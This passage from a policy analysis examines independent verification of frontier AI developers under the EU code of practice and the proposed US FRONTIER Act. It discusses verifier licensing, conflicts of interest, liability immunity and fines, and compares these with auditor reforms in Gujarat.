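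The European Union's code of practice asks developers to have qualified independent evaluators test their most advanced models. It exempts models similar to one already shown to be safe, and developers that look for a qualified evaluator but cannot find one. Brundage and colleagues find that the code covers misuse and unintended behaviour more fully than the California and New York laws do. But the developer still chooses the evaluator. The Commission has its own power to evaluate models, and could make up for this by testing a random sample, much as the engineering colleges rechecked Gujarat's chimneys.

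### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed proposal for compulsory checks is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported OpenAI's support. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that no AI bill that had cleared a committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September. A literature search found no later action on the FRONTIER Act.

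The strictest duties would fall on developers that had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years. Each would have to hire a private verifier licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce. The verifier would judge whether the developer's framework, management and safeguards were adequate, including for models used only inside the company. It would report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not suppress it. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the same period would need a yearly audit of whether they had followed their own frameworks.

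| Design choice | What the evidence favours | FRONTIER Act, for the largest developers |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment and pay | A public body assigns the verifier and pays it from a central fund | The developer chooses and pays a licensed verifier |
| Claims to check | Every important claim and a random draw of the rest | The verifier decides, subject to minimum requirements |
| Accuracy of verifiers | Cases with known answers and random repeats | The government approves their methods and may order repeats |
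| Publication | First and final verdicts | A summary and a redacted report within 30 days |
| Rechecks | The verdict lapses after a significant change | A new report within seven days if the verifier finds that an earlier verdict no longer holds |
| Penalties | Release waits for the check, with fines for deception | Up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues, and emergency orders for imminent catastrophic risks |

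Supporters like the bill's reliance on private verifiers. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that licensing verifiers lets methods change with the technology, which detailed standards in law could not do. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, welcomes the prospect of a competitive market. Flexibility is an advantage in a field where tests go out of date within months. Competition could do harm, though, if verifiers compete for developers' approval. In Gujarat, it drove the price of an audit below the cost of doing one.

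The FRONTIER Act's licensing system closely resembles Gujarat's before the trial, which also relied on certified auditors who reported directly to the regulator. The Act goes further by barring conflicts of interest, giving verifiers access to unredacted records and making them disclose any material limit on that access. AI verifiers would also get far more public attention than auditors of textile mills. These differences may help, but nobody has tested whether they are enough when the client chooses the auditor.

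A verifier can lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to lack adequate protection, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. This rule might lead a cautious verifier to list every conceivable weakness, much as patent owners declare every conceivable patent, and a long list of trivial warnings could hide a serious one. The verifier's wish to keep its client would push it to list fewer weaknesses, but neither incentive encourages accuracy.

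Licensed verifiers would also be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes involving the models they had assessed, unless victims could show by clear and convincing evidence that the verifier had committed wilful misconduct. Without this immunity, few firms might accept the work, since one catastrophe could bankrupt them. But the immunity would leave the risk of losing the licence as a verifier's main reason to be careful.

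A developer can also pass a compliance audit by promising almost nothing in its framework. The bill addresses this by having the government set minimum requirements for frameworks and having verifiers judge whether the largest developers' protections are adequate. The bill's test of adequacy is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, so two competent verifiers could disagree about the same evidence because one values the benefits more highly. Until the government translates that test into specific thresholds, verifiers should report separately on whether a developer kept its promises and whether those promises were meaningful.

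The bill's daily fines could total $161 million if a false statement stood for 162 days and a court treated each day as a continuing violation. But the ban on false statements in developers' published reports on their models covers only those made knowingly, and exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The government could suspend a model in an emergency, but a failed check would not by itself delay a release.

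The shortage of experts could also delay the system, because the duty to hire a verifier would begin no sooner than a year after the government licenses the first one able to take on a client. The bill provides for a yearly official report on how many verifiers exist, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are.

Congress could correct the bill's largest weakness by letting the Under Secretary assign verifiers and pay them from a levy. The bill already charges large developers a fee to cover the cost of registering them, so a second fee would not be a big change. Congress could also require the government to repeat a random share of assessments each year, instead of only allowing it to order repeats. Both changes would bring the system closer to the one that worked in Gujarat, without requiring Congress to set a danger threshold for models.
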